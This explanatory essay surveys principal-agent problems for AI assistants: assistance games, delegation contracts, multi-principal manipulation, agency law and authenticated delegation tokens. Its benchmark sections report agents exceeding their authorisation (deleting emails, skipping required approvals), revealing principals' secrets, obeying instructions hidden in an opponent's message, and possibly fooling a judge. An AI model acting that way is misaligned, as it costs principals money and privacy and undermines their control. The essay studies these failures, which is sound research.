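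The players were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. If a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant broke others like them. CIRL predicts this behaviour, since a correction is evidence about θ. But the behaviour is weak evidence about the off-switch game, because the assistant had no way to prevent corrections in Minecraft and nothing to gain from preventing them.

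The study also left out several difficulties of real assistance. The players could see exactly what they were meant to build, and the goal didn't change while they were building. The researchers had a dataset of typical goals for training and a formula that scored any grid against any goal, and few real tasks have either. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same dataset, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant would help a player who wanted to build something else, such as a bridge.

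### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, in which human ratings can reward a model for looking successful, as in the example of the hidden error messages. They add that developers usually have people compare single replies, which discourages a model from asking a clarifying question that only helps later in the conversation. In an assistance game, the reward covers the whole interaction, including the later benefit of a useful question.

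Their experiment doesn't test this comparison, because it has no RLHF assistant. They explain that the standard method isn't designed for a second player, and that people would find it hard to rate single actions, such as a step left rather than up.

The paper outlines how to train a language model in an assistance game but leaves the training to future work. The messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed it, so an assistant that merely fooled the user would get a low reward. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user might miss.

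This plan removes the incentive to fool the user, but the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge or exploiting something the tests leave out. In Minecraft, unrealistic human models produced poor assistants, and a language model that simulates the user may be unrealistic in ways that are harder to measure.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) avoid modelling the person's goal. They consider modelling it the main difficulty of assistance games, since a slightly wrong reward function can lead to harmful behaviour. Their assistant instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much her actions influence what happens next. The online overview *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by several of the same researchers, among recent work in the field. Unlike the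 assistant in an assistance game, an agent trained for empowerment has no belief about θ and doesn't share a reward that depends on it.

### What two learners can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee, and nobody knows how far it is from the best possible assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee, but for the much simpler repeated game described earlier, where the human's preference may change from round to round.

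They measure performance by assistance regret. After T rounds, it is

Regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward earned)

The best pair is the one that would have earned the most over the actual sequence of preferences, and α is the share of its reward that the players aim for. Suppose the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 450. Their regret is 800 − 450 = 350 if α = 1, and 0.63 × 800 − 450 = 54 if α = 0.63. Learning succeeds at a given α if the average regret per round falls to zero or below as the game goes on.

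With 20 preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ human policies and 10¹⁰ assistant policies, which makes 10³⁰ possible pairs. The human can always choose the best action for her preference once she knows the assistant's policy, so it is enough to search over assistant policies. There are still many of these, and their number grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

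The problem has a helpful structure, though. Suppose that Nora wants one of six styles of house, all equally likely, and the assistant has three building plans:

| Plan | Styles it suits |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 |
| Y | 4, 5, 6 |
| Z | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Nora can signal only by placing her first block on the left or on the right. The assistant's policy assigns a plan to each side, and she picks the side whose plan suits her style. A policy's value is therefore the number of styles that at least one of its plans suits. X and Y together suit all six styles, while X and Z suit five.

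Plan X adds three styles if the assistant has no other plan, but only one if it already has Z. A function with such diminishing returns is called submodular. In the general game, an assistant policy is a set of pairs, each made up of a human action and a reply. The policy's value for a given preference is the reward of the best pair in the set. Adding a pair never lowers this value, and adds less the more pairs the set already has. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a submodular function while giving each human action exactly one reply.

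The simplest efficient approximate method for this problem is to keep adding the plan that helps most. Here it starts with Z and ends with five styles instead of six. With k signals, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best policy, so at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left at the end. That limit is 25% for two signals and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The method therefore always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more general method that first lets the assistant mix replies in any proportion and then rounds the mixture to a definite policy.

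The proof that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share uses the maximum coverage problem, which here means choosing k plans to suit as many styles as possible. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k plans suit every style from cases where no k plans suit noticeably more than 63% of them. An efficient learner that guaranteed 70% could tell these cases apart, because it would earn at least 70% in the first and could not in the second. Every problem in NP would then have an efficient randomised algorithm, which would mean RP = NP.

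The two players must also learn to work together without a central planner. In the proof, the human rarely changes her plan, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. It can adapt quickly by running a separate learning algorithm for each human action. It needs no model of her or of θ, because it learns from the reward after each round.

The guarantee has several restrictions:

- Each round stands alone, so a block that a player places in one round isn't there in the next. Longer interactions under a single preference remain an open problem.
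- Only the human has private information.
- The sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. If an adversary could choose each preference after studying the players' past behaviour, no learning algorithm could always come close to the best fixed pair. With two signals and at least three preferences, the average loss could be at least 1/6 per round, where a perfect round is worth 1.
- The running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which is no help in Minecraft, where there are over 10⁴⁰⁰.

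The 63% limit is also a worst case, so it doesn't rule out assistants that do much better on houses, which have regular structures that a network can learn.

### How much of the original game remains

| | CIRL | AssistanceZero | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | Plays her part of the best pair | Follows a fixed model in training | Runs a learning algorithm |
| Source of the human model | Assumption that she never errs | Recordings of five people, plus search | Designed by the researchers |
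| Agent's evidence about the goal | Her actions | Her actions | Her actions and the reward |
| Goal | Fixed | Fixed for each house | May change every round |
| State of the world | Carries over | Carries over | None |

AssistanceZero keeps the shared reward and the hidden goal, but the human no longer adapts to the assistant during training. In this respect, it is closer to the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues than to CIRL. Real players can adapt, and after many sessions they might learn to place blocks mainly to show the assistant what they want. The study was too short to tell whether this would happen, or whether the assistant would still understand them if it did. In the repeated game, the human is still a second player, but she has to follow an algorithm few people would follow by hand.

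Both systems still give the two players the same reward, which can be a poor choice if the person wants to get better at the task herself. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the players different rewards. The learner flies a racing drone and wants to do well now, while the AI coach is rewarded for how well she would later fly alone. The coach may therefore step back and let her fail, which it would have no reason to do if it shared her reward. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

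## When principal and agent do not share one goal

In an assistance game, the agent has nothing to gain from serving its principal badly. But an agent that pays for its own computing power can gain by doing less work or using a cheaper model, because it keeps whatever it saves.

### Paying an agent that chooses its own model

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, return to the payment rules of economics. Their agent is a specialist that takes on tasks, picks one of several publicly available language models to do them, and decides how many tokens (the word fragments a model produces) to buy for each task. The principal sees only the quality of the result, so both choices are hidden actions in Arrow's sense.

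She offers a linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share α of the result's value and leaves her the rest. Quality rises with the number of tokens x, but each extra token adds less:

q(x) = M · (1 − exp(−k · x))

Here M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k sets how fast it gets there. If a token costs c, the agent picks the x that maximises α · q(x) − c · x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

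x* = (1/k) · ln(α / τ), where τ = c / (M · k)

If its share is below τ, even the first token costs the agent more than it earns, so it spends nothing.

With two models to choose from, the agent compares the profit it can make with each. Suppose the cheaper, weaker model becomes profitable at a lower share than the better one. As the share rises, extra quality is worth more to the agent, and the agent switches to the better model at exactly one share, θ. If θ is above 1, no contract of this kind makes it switch. If the better model becomes profitable at a lower share than the weaker one, the agent always uses the better model.

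To put numbers on these curves, Sreenivas and Larson ran six small open-weight models on two sets of test questions, MATH and MMLU-Pro. They also allowed for an opening stretch of tokens in which a model is still reasoning and has no answer to show. For two Llama models on MATH, they found:

| Model | Highest accuracy | k | Tokens before any answer | Assumed cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
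| Llama 1B | 50% | 0.00529 | 134 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3B | 82% | 0.00473 | 177 | 0.02 |

Suppose Nora hires such an agent to solve a set of maths problems. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth €1 to her, and the costs in the table are in euros for each token the agent allows per question. The formulas then give:

| Agent's share | Model it picks | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Nora keeps | Agent's profit |
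|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1B | 513 | 43% | €37.2 | €3.5 |
| 36% | 1B | 691 | 47% | €30.3 | €13.6 |
| 37% | 3B | 594 | 71% | €44.5 | €14.2 |

The agent switches at a share of about 37%. At 36%, Nora pays a lot for a model that can hardly improve further. Raising the share by one more percentage point adds €14 to what she keeps.

If the agent had only one model, Nora's best offer would be √τ, which is 14% for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. But at 23% the agent would choose the smaller model, so her best contract is the lowest share that makes it switch to the larger one. If she could see which model it used and insist on the larger one, she could offer 23% and keep €49, over €4 more than she keeps when the choice is hidden.

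The principal could also let the agent keep the full value and charge it a fee of about €62 in advance, which economists call selling the firm. The agent would then bear the full cost and get the full benefit of every token, so it would choose the efficient model and budget. This works only if the agent can pay before it has earned anything. Without such a fee, the principal is back to choosing what share of the value the agent gets.

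In the experiments, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trying options and observing the payoff, played the agent. It learned to switch at 0.409 for the Llama pair, where the theory predicted 0.367, and most of the other learned thresholds were also within about 15% of the predictions. A second bandit, playing the principal, settled on a share close to the best one. These results show that simple learners can find the predicted contract. They are weaker evidence about real markets, because the researchers set most of the prices so that a switch would occur and used only questions with known answers, whereas a principal who can't check the answers can't base payment on their quality.

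The self-interested "agent" is the bandit, which the researchers rewarded with profit. It uses language models to answer the questions, and nothing in the experiments suggests that these models have interests of their own. In a variation, larger language models replaced the bandit and chose the model and budget, but the researchers prompted them to maximise profit. The conflict with the principal comes from who pays for the tokens, so it would remain even if every language model did exactly what its operator asked.

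### Several principals and one agent

If the people an agent serves disagree, it can't share all their goals, even if it has no costs or interests of its own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to this case. The agent maximises some combination of the principals' rewards, such as their sum, and has to learn each principal's reward from what she does. Each principal cares only about her own reward, so she may have a reason to mislead the agent.

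Suppose Nora and two colleagues, Omar and Pia, share an agent that orders lunch for their team. Nora values soup at 5, pasta at 4 and salad at 1. Each of them first orders for the whole team on one day. The agent then orders the dish that most of them chose, or picks one at random if there is a tie. Omar orders pasta and Pia orders salad.

If Nora orders soup, there is a three-way tie, and the agent's order is worth (5 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 3.33 to her on average. If she orders pasta, the agent orders pasta, which is worth 4. She would therefore gain by pretending to like pasta best.

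The demonstrations work like votes here, and the agent's order is like the election result. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that no deterministic voting procedure gives every voter a strategy that is best whatever the others do, unless one voter decides alone or only two outcomes are possible. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same holds for agents that learn from several people, provided that the demonstrations matter little compared with what the agent does afterwards. Adding chance helps little, because a later theorem of Gibbard's shows that a procedure with chance can give every voter such a strategy only if it is a lottery over rules that each allow at most two outcomes or leave the choice to one person.

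The proviso matters because a demonstration has consequences of its own, unlike a vote. On the day Nora orders for the team, she has to eat what she orders:

| Nora orders | Her own day | One day of the agent's orders | Total | Total if the agent orders for 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (honest) | 5 | 3.33 | 8.33 | 71.7 |
| Pasta (misleading) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 84 |

Lying leaves her worse off if the agent orders only once, because the lost bowl of soup outweighs what she gains, but better off if it orders for 20 days.

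With more demonstrations, Nora gives up more by lying, because she has to order pasta on more than half of her own days for the agent to take it for her favourite. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if the agent acts once, everyone's best strategy is to be mostly honest once the number of demonstrations each person gives exceeds 2C/ε. Here C is an upper limit on how much anyone values their favourite option, and ε is a lower limit on how much more they value it than their next best option. With C = 5 and ε = 1, the threshold is ten demonstrations each. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the guarantee excludes people who are nearly indifferent between their two best options, and the demonstrations are no longer negligible.

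But people want an agent so that they can stop doing the task themselves. With 20 days of the agent's orders at stake, Nora would have to order about 26 lunches before lying stopped being worthwhile, which is more than the agent would order.

Inverse reinforcement learning is open to the same kind of manipulation. An agent that learns one reward function from two people's pooled demonstrations tends to aim for their average. If one person wants an office at 22 degrees and a colleague demonstrates 18, the first person's best strategy is to demonstrate 26. In a simulated grid world, Fickinger and colleagues computed a near-best demonstration for one person given another's. Honesty was best when the two had similar tastes, but when their tastes differed, the better demonstration departed from the path the first person would have preferred.

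Even when all the principals are honest, an agent that learns only their favourites can choose badly. Suppose Omar and Pia both value pasta at 5 and soup at 4, while Nora values soup at 10 and pasta at 0. The agent orders pasta, for a total of 10, when soup would give them 18. An agent with one principal needs to know only her favourite, but an agent with several also needs to know how much each of them cares. Fickinger and colleagues propose an agent that refuses to carry out the same choice twice for the same person, which makes people reveal their second and third choices. The agent then knows their rankings but not the strength of their preferences, so some loss remains in the worst case.

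Companies that develop language models deal with some of these conflicts by ranking the principals. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's rules first, then instructions from the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has the model trust the company, the business (which it calls the operator) and the user in roughly that order, but users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. A strict ranking resembles the one-person rule in Gibbard's theorem. The party at the top has no reason to misstate what it wants, but the others' wishes count only on matters that party leaves open.

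### Several principals, each with an agent

Agents working for different people also interact with each other. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study games in which every principal has one agent and only the agents act. They distinguish control problems, where an agent does not do what its principal wants, from cooperation problems, where agents serve their own principals well but still interfere with each other.

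In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6 to the car, and a road along the beachfront, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose that Nora and Omar are the passengers. Omar wants what his car wants, but Nora would rather see the sea, so for her the 6 and the 2 are the other way round:

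| Nora's car, then Omar's | Payoff of Nora's car | Payoff of Omar's car | Nora's own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. Nora gets −1 and Omar gets 3. If her car had her preferences, it would take the beachfront, and both passengers would get 6. This is a control problem, and correcting her car's goal solves it.

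Suppose that Nora and her car have the same goal. Both cars still take the autobahn, and the passengers get 3 each. They would average 4 if one car took the beachfront, but neither car has a reason to switch. The passengers already have perfect control over their cars, so making the cars more faithful to them won't raise their average.

Sourbut and colleagues split each problem into alignment, which concerns what the players want, and capability, which concerns how well they pursue it. In the first version of the example, their four measures have these values when both cars take the autobahn:

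| Measure | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | 0.16 for Nora, 1 for Omar |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best reply to what the others do | 1 for both cars |
| Collective alignment | How similar each agent's preferences are to the agents' joint welfare | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between selfish play and the best joint outcome the agents close | 0 |

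To find individual alignment, one subtracts the average from each player's payoffs and rescales them to length 1, so that only preferences count and not the units. If û and u are the results for the principal and the agent, then

individual alignment = 1 − ½ · ‖û − u‖

This is 1 if the two have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones.

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much the principals lose compared with their best possible outcome. The bound is the sum of a term for imperfect individual alignment, one for the agents' individual mistakes, one for their failure to cooperate, and a remainder. Collective alignment limits how good the best outcome can be. In the example, the cars can average at most 4, but they would average 6 if each had the autobahn to itself. The theorem limits this gap to 2.8, and the actual gap is 2.

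The remainder arises because the principals may not get the best total even if each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and all the agents cooperate perfectly. Preferences don't fix a scale, so Omar's car could score its outcomes with numbers ten times as large as those Nora's car uses. Cars that maximised the sum of their own payoffs would then nearly always favour Omar. The outcome would be lopsided, though still efficient in that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

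In simulations with small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was much easier to estimate from a limited number of observations. Capability is hard to estimate because an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved, which agents of fixed ability may never show. The estimates assumed that the observer could see everyone's payoffs, but an airline dealing with Nora's agent can't see them.

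### How often agents exceed their authority

In these models, the researchers set the agent's goal, whereas an observer of a language model sees only its behaviour. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measures how often language-model agents do things their principal didn't authorise. In one example, Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. It sends her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. She loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a safety test that checks only for harm.

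Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped. The researchers turned each case into a task with an instruction, a definition of completion, and a list of actions outside the authorisation. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure to expand the set to 286 tasks. An agent could finish every task within its authorisation, but no access control stopped it from overstepping. A simulated principal replied to the agent's questions and otherwise stayed silent.

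The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness.

| Comparison | Rate of overstepping |
|---|---|
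| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Overstepping does direct harm or does none | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instruction or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% |

Only the last two differences are statistically significant. The ordinary pressures, which include a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, and a tempting item just outside the task, led agents to overstep more often than text an attacker had planted for that purpose. Developers may have trained these models to resist such attacks, which would explain why the planted text was less effective.

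The difference between agents that asked and agents that didn't is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but agents may also ask more often when it is obvious that they are near a limit. The simulated principal also always refused requests that went too far, whereas a real one might approve such a request after answering many others that day.

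Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. They built every task around a known failure and added pressure to repeat it, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. It could also be higher for long assignments, since they limited each run to five minutes. The comparisons between conditions are more informative than the overall rate.

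### Agents that negotiate

An agent that negotiates for someone has more ways to let her down, because it knows things that the other side would like to know. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, presents a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which tests agents against duties that American agency law imposes on human representatives. An episode counts as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome and meets three conditions:

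- it accepts nothing worse than the principal's limit;
- it asks her first wherever she has required it;
- it keeps her limit and her other secrets to itself.

Liu also measured candour and diligence but left them out of this score.

The other side follows a fixed program, so every model faces the same opponent. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the opponent offers exactly that and won't improve on it. In one episode, an agent sought a credit on an internet bill for a principal who would accept no less than $145. The company's representative offered $140. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The company paid $145.

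Liu tested 17 open-weight models on 1,435 scenarios. A simple program with hand-written rules achieved faithful success in 92% of them, so the task is feasible, although the program's author knew how the scenarios were made. When the program's messages included an added sentence that revealed the limit, the program's average gain above that limit fell from 70% of what was achievable to zero.

| Result for the language models | Lowest model | Highest model |
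|---|---|---|
| Faithful success | 6% | 75% |
| Accepted a deal below the limit | 1% | 26% |
| Revealed the limit | 2% | 80% |
| Made a deal or shared a document without a required approval | 2% | 23% |
| Obeyed an instruction hidden in the opponent's message | 5% | 57% |

The last row covers only the episodes that contained such an instruction. The models reached 13,755 agreements, and 48% of these involved at least one breach. The share was 18% for the best model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and 96% for the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B. A principal who knew only that her agent had made a deal couldn't tell whether it had served her faithfully.

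These percentages probably don't carry over to the strongest models available. Liu tested only models with up to 120 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off or set low. The opponent is also harsher than most. Liu cites work in which language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned about, so a real disclosure may do less harm than it does here.

### Different goal, misread goal or unclear grant

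An agent may exceed its authority because its goal differs from its principal's, because it has misunderstood what she wants, or because she never made clear what it may do. Better contracts or training address differing goals, better inference addresses misunderstanding, and clearer instructions address unclear authority.

Unclear grants of authority could explain much of the overstepping in AuthorizationBench. Its designers made sure that nothing the agent could read would reveal where its authority ended. The instructions were therefore incomplete, as contracts are, and the agent had to infer its limits from them and the circumstances. Even careful readers can disagree about those limits. In one task, the principal asked the agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. A human annotator thought this went beyond the request,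 but the language model that judged the runs did not.

In Liu's benchmark, the mandate stated the principal's limit and when the agent had to ask for approval. Some models still skipped a required approval in more than a fifth of episodes, and an unclear mandate can't explain that.

In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, many of the negotiation failures look more like low capability than low alignment. The models that reached fewer agreements also tended to be less faithful. When models revealed the principal's limit, they cost her money and gained nothing themselves. When she tightened her limit partway through, 13% of later agreements met only the old one, as if the model were still working from her earlier wishes.

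Incompetence explains overstepping less well on the other benchmark. More reasoning didn't reduce overstepping there, and across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, overstepping was unrelated to how many tasks the agents finished. The agents may instead pay too little attention to unstated limits, or training may have taught them to value thoroughness over restraint.

An agent that follows instructions hidden in the opponent's message has arguably made another mistake. It may understand what each party wants but be wrong about which one is its principal, an error that a game with one principal can't represent.

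Neither benchmark varied what the model stood to gain, so neither can establish that a model has a goal of its own. The contract model suggests a test for this. The profit-seeking agent changed models when its share rose from 36% to 37%, though the value of the work to Nora stayed the same. An agent that cared only about the value of the work and its total cost would have made the same choice at both shares. For unclear grants, a simpler experiment would repeat the AuthorizationBench tasks with the limits written into the instruction. If a model then overstepped less, the original instructions were part of the problem. If it overstepped as often and could restate the limits correctly, misunderstanding would be an unlikely explanation.

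Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of duties to the prompt made no significant difference to faithful success. Separate code that checked binding steps before they took effect prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements, without anyone having to know why the model attempted them. Faithful success still didn't rise significantly, because the code didn't read the agent's messages and the model kept revealing its principal's secrets.

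## Credentials that show whom an agent acts for

In Liu's experiment, code acting on the principal's behalf checked the agent's binding steps. When Nora's agent asks to buy a ticket to Lisbon, the airline can't tell whether any such code exists. It sees only a request to spend her money, and doesn't know what she wants or what the agent believes she wants. If she later denies having authorised the purchase, someone has to bear the loss.

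### Authority between people

When the agent is a person, the law of agency settles such disputes. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) sets out its main rules. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told him to do. This includes implied authority to do whatever he can reasonably understand the task to require. In one of the paper's examples, a principal wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable lately. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and may owe the principal the extra $50.

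*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) explains that a principal can be responsible for an act she never authorised if a reasonable third party would have thought the agent had authority for it. This rule, called apparent authority, protects outsiders who deal with the agent. Suppose Nora has for years paid for whatever a human travel agent booked with an airline, and then privately tells him to spend no more than €400. If he buys a €600 ticket, she will probably have to pay the airline, because it couldn't have known about the limit. She can then claim €200 from the travel agent.

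The agent also has a duty of loyalty, which requires him to act for the principal's benefit in everything he does in the role. The travel agent who sold Nora the direct flight because it earned him €15 more in commission would breach this duty. In theory, the principal need not list everything the agent must not do, because the duty fills some of the gaps in an incomplete contract.

These rules fit software badly because a program doesn't agree to act under the principal's control, as a human agent does. A human agent who misbehaves may also face financial or even criminal penalties, but a program can't pay Nora back €200.

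Loyalty is harder to secure because a third party, the company that runs the agent, can influence what it does. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays the higher price because its company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. Riedl and Desai add that computer science has paid little attention to outsiders, who need to know who the principal is before deciding whether to do business with her.

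Existing law answers some of the questions this raises. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, but the judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible. That case was about a company's own software, so it doesn't settle whether a customer must pay for what her agent buys. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, is more relevant to that question. Under it, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught.

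There is still little legal research on the subject. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) found 21 peer-reviewed papers on the governance of such agents from 2020 to 2025. They class only five as legal analysis, including Riedl and Desai's paper and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents*.

### What the airline should be able to verify

South and colleagues want outsiders to rely less on appearances. Under their proposal, which they call authenticated delegation, the user gives her agent a digital authorisation that a relying party can verify. The airline should be able to confirm that:

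- it is dealing with an AI agent;
- the agent acts for a specific person;
- that person has given it the permissions it needs for what it is trying to do.

Common ways of using agents establish none of this. Nora could paste her card number into the agent's prompt and tell it to spend at most €400, but the limit would hold only if the model followed her instruction and nobody tricked it. She could also give the agent her airline password, but the airline would then think it was dealing with Nora herself.

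Companies also let agents log in with people's credentials. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about private equity firms whose AI assistants use a partner's credentials to examine planned mergers. It also described insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs then show only the human, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent made a decision. These examples come from the foundation's members and don't show how common the practice is, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes sharing credentials with agents as a common pattern.

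### OAuth and OpenID Connect

South and colleagues build on two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012, lets a person give one service limited access to her account at another. Suppose Nora wants an online calendar to show the flights she has booked. Without OAuth, she might have to give the calendar her airline password, which would also let it cancel her flights. With OAuth, the process is roughly as follows:

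1. The calendar sends her to the airline's authorization server with a request to read her bookings.
2. She logs in there, so the calendar never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The server issues an access token, a piece of data that represents this permission.
4. The calendar presents the token whenever it wants to read her bookings, and the airline checks that the token covers the request.

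The calendar can keep reading her bookings while she is offline. She can withdraw the permission without changing her password.

OAuth handles permissions but doesn't provide a standard way to tell a service who the user is. OpenID Connect, which dates from 2014, adds one. When a shop lets Nora log in with her Google account, Google acts as the OpenID Provider. It checks who she is and issues an ID token, a signed statement about her that the shop can verify.

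The signature makes the statement hard to forge. The provider creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the token, the check fails.

### A token for one flight

Authenticated delegation uses three tokens. Nora first logs in to her OpenID Provider and gets an ordinary ID token. She then registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's supplier does so in the background, and the agent gets its own ID token. Finally, Nora signs a delegation token that authorises this agent to act for her.

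The agent's ID token can also describe the agent's capabilities. South and colleagues give the example of a physician's agent that reads only text. It logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials and suggests a diagnosis without considering a specialist's video. It adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the available information, but the physician overlooks the warning. If the agent's credentials had stated its limits, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

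They list what a delegation token should contain but leave the exact format open. Nora's might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| User | Hash of Nora's ID token |
| Agent | Hash of the agent's ID token |
| Purpose | Book a trip to Lisbon |
| Where it is valid | This airline's booking service |
| Permitted actions | Search for fares and buy one ticket to Lisbon |
| Spending limit | €400 in total |
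| Expiry | 8 May, 18:00 |
| Revocation | Web address where the airline can ask whether Nora has withdrawn the token |
| Records | Web address where the airline can log what the agent does |
| Signature | Made with Nora's secret key |

A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and in practice no two pieces of data have the same one. The two hashes tie the delegation token to one person and one agent. The token names a single airline because two airlines, each checking only its own sales, could together sell the agent €700 of tickets under a €400 limit.

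When the agent asks to buy a ticket, the airline can make its checks in this order:

1. It checks that the agent's ID token has a valid signature from a provider it trusts, and that the sender holds the agent's secret key. This tells it which agent it is dealing with.
2. It checks the signature on Nora's ID token, which tells it who the principal is.
3. It checks Nora's signature on the delegation token and compares the two hashes with the ID tokens. Otherwise an agent could use a delegation token that Nora had signed for a different agent.
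4. It checks that the delegation token has not expired, and asks the revocation address whether she has withdrawn it.
5. It compares the request with the permitted actions and the spending limit.
6. If everything is in order, it sells the ticket and records the sale under both the agent's identity and Nora's.

The proof in the first step matters because tokens can be stolen. NIST warns that anyone who obtains an ordinary bearer token can use it, and that people often leave such tokens unprotected in logs and configuration files. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession reduces this risk by requiring the sender to prove that it holds a key tied to the token.

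With the direct flight at €350 and the connecting one at €200, these requests would have the following results:

| Request | Airline's response |
|---|---|
| Direct flight on 3 May | Sells the ticket |
| Direct flight on 9 May | Refuses, because the token has expired. Nora has to sign a new one. |
| Direct flight on 3 May, after Nora revoked the token on 2 May | Refuses if it asks the revocation address. If it relies on an answer it saved on 1 May, it sells the ticket. |
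| Direct flight on 3 May, after the fare rises to €420 | Refuses, because the token is €20 too narrow. The agent can book the connecting flight or ask Nora for a higher limit. |
| Direct flight with a €45 suitcase on 3 May | Refuses the suitcase. The total of €395 is within the limit, but the token permits only a ticket. |
| Connecting flight on 3 May | Sells the ticket |

In the fifth row, a human travel agent might well have had implied authority to add a suitcase for a long trip. The airline's software can't infer what Nora would reasonably have meant, so the token has to list every permission.

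The purchase in the last row is fully authorised, but if Nora is hurried, the connecting flight leaves her €100 worse off than the direct one. The airline would also sell the ticket if the agent had chosen that flight because the airline pays the agent's company a commission. The token gives the airline evidence of the agent's authority, but not of θ or the agent's loyalty.

Signing is also a practical difficulty for Nora, because an ordinary password login doesn't give her a secret key. Her device or her provider would have to manage one for her. In an appendix, South and colleagues suggest that the provider could issue the delegation token on her behalf. The airline would then have to trust the provider that she had approved it.

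A more serious gap is that the airline can identify only agents that identify themselves. An agent with Nora's password can log in as Nora and present no agent ID. NIST considers consumer services the harder case because they have little or no control over which agents their customers use. It argues that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. South and colleagues suggest that websites could direct agents to a separate entrance through robots.txt, the file that lists which pages automated visitors may use. But an agent can ignore that file.

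### From instructions to permissions

Nora is more likely to say "Book me a flight to Lisbon, but don't spend a fortune" than to write a table of permissions. South and colleagues propose that a language model should turn such an instruction into structured rules, which she then corrects and approves. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write a project's folders but not the financial ones. The model finds the relevant folders, writes a rule for each group of folders, and shows the user the rules.

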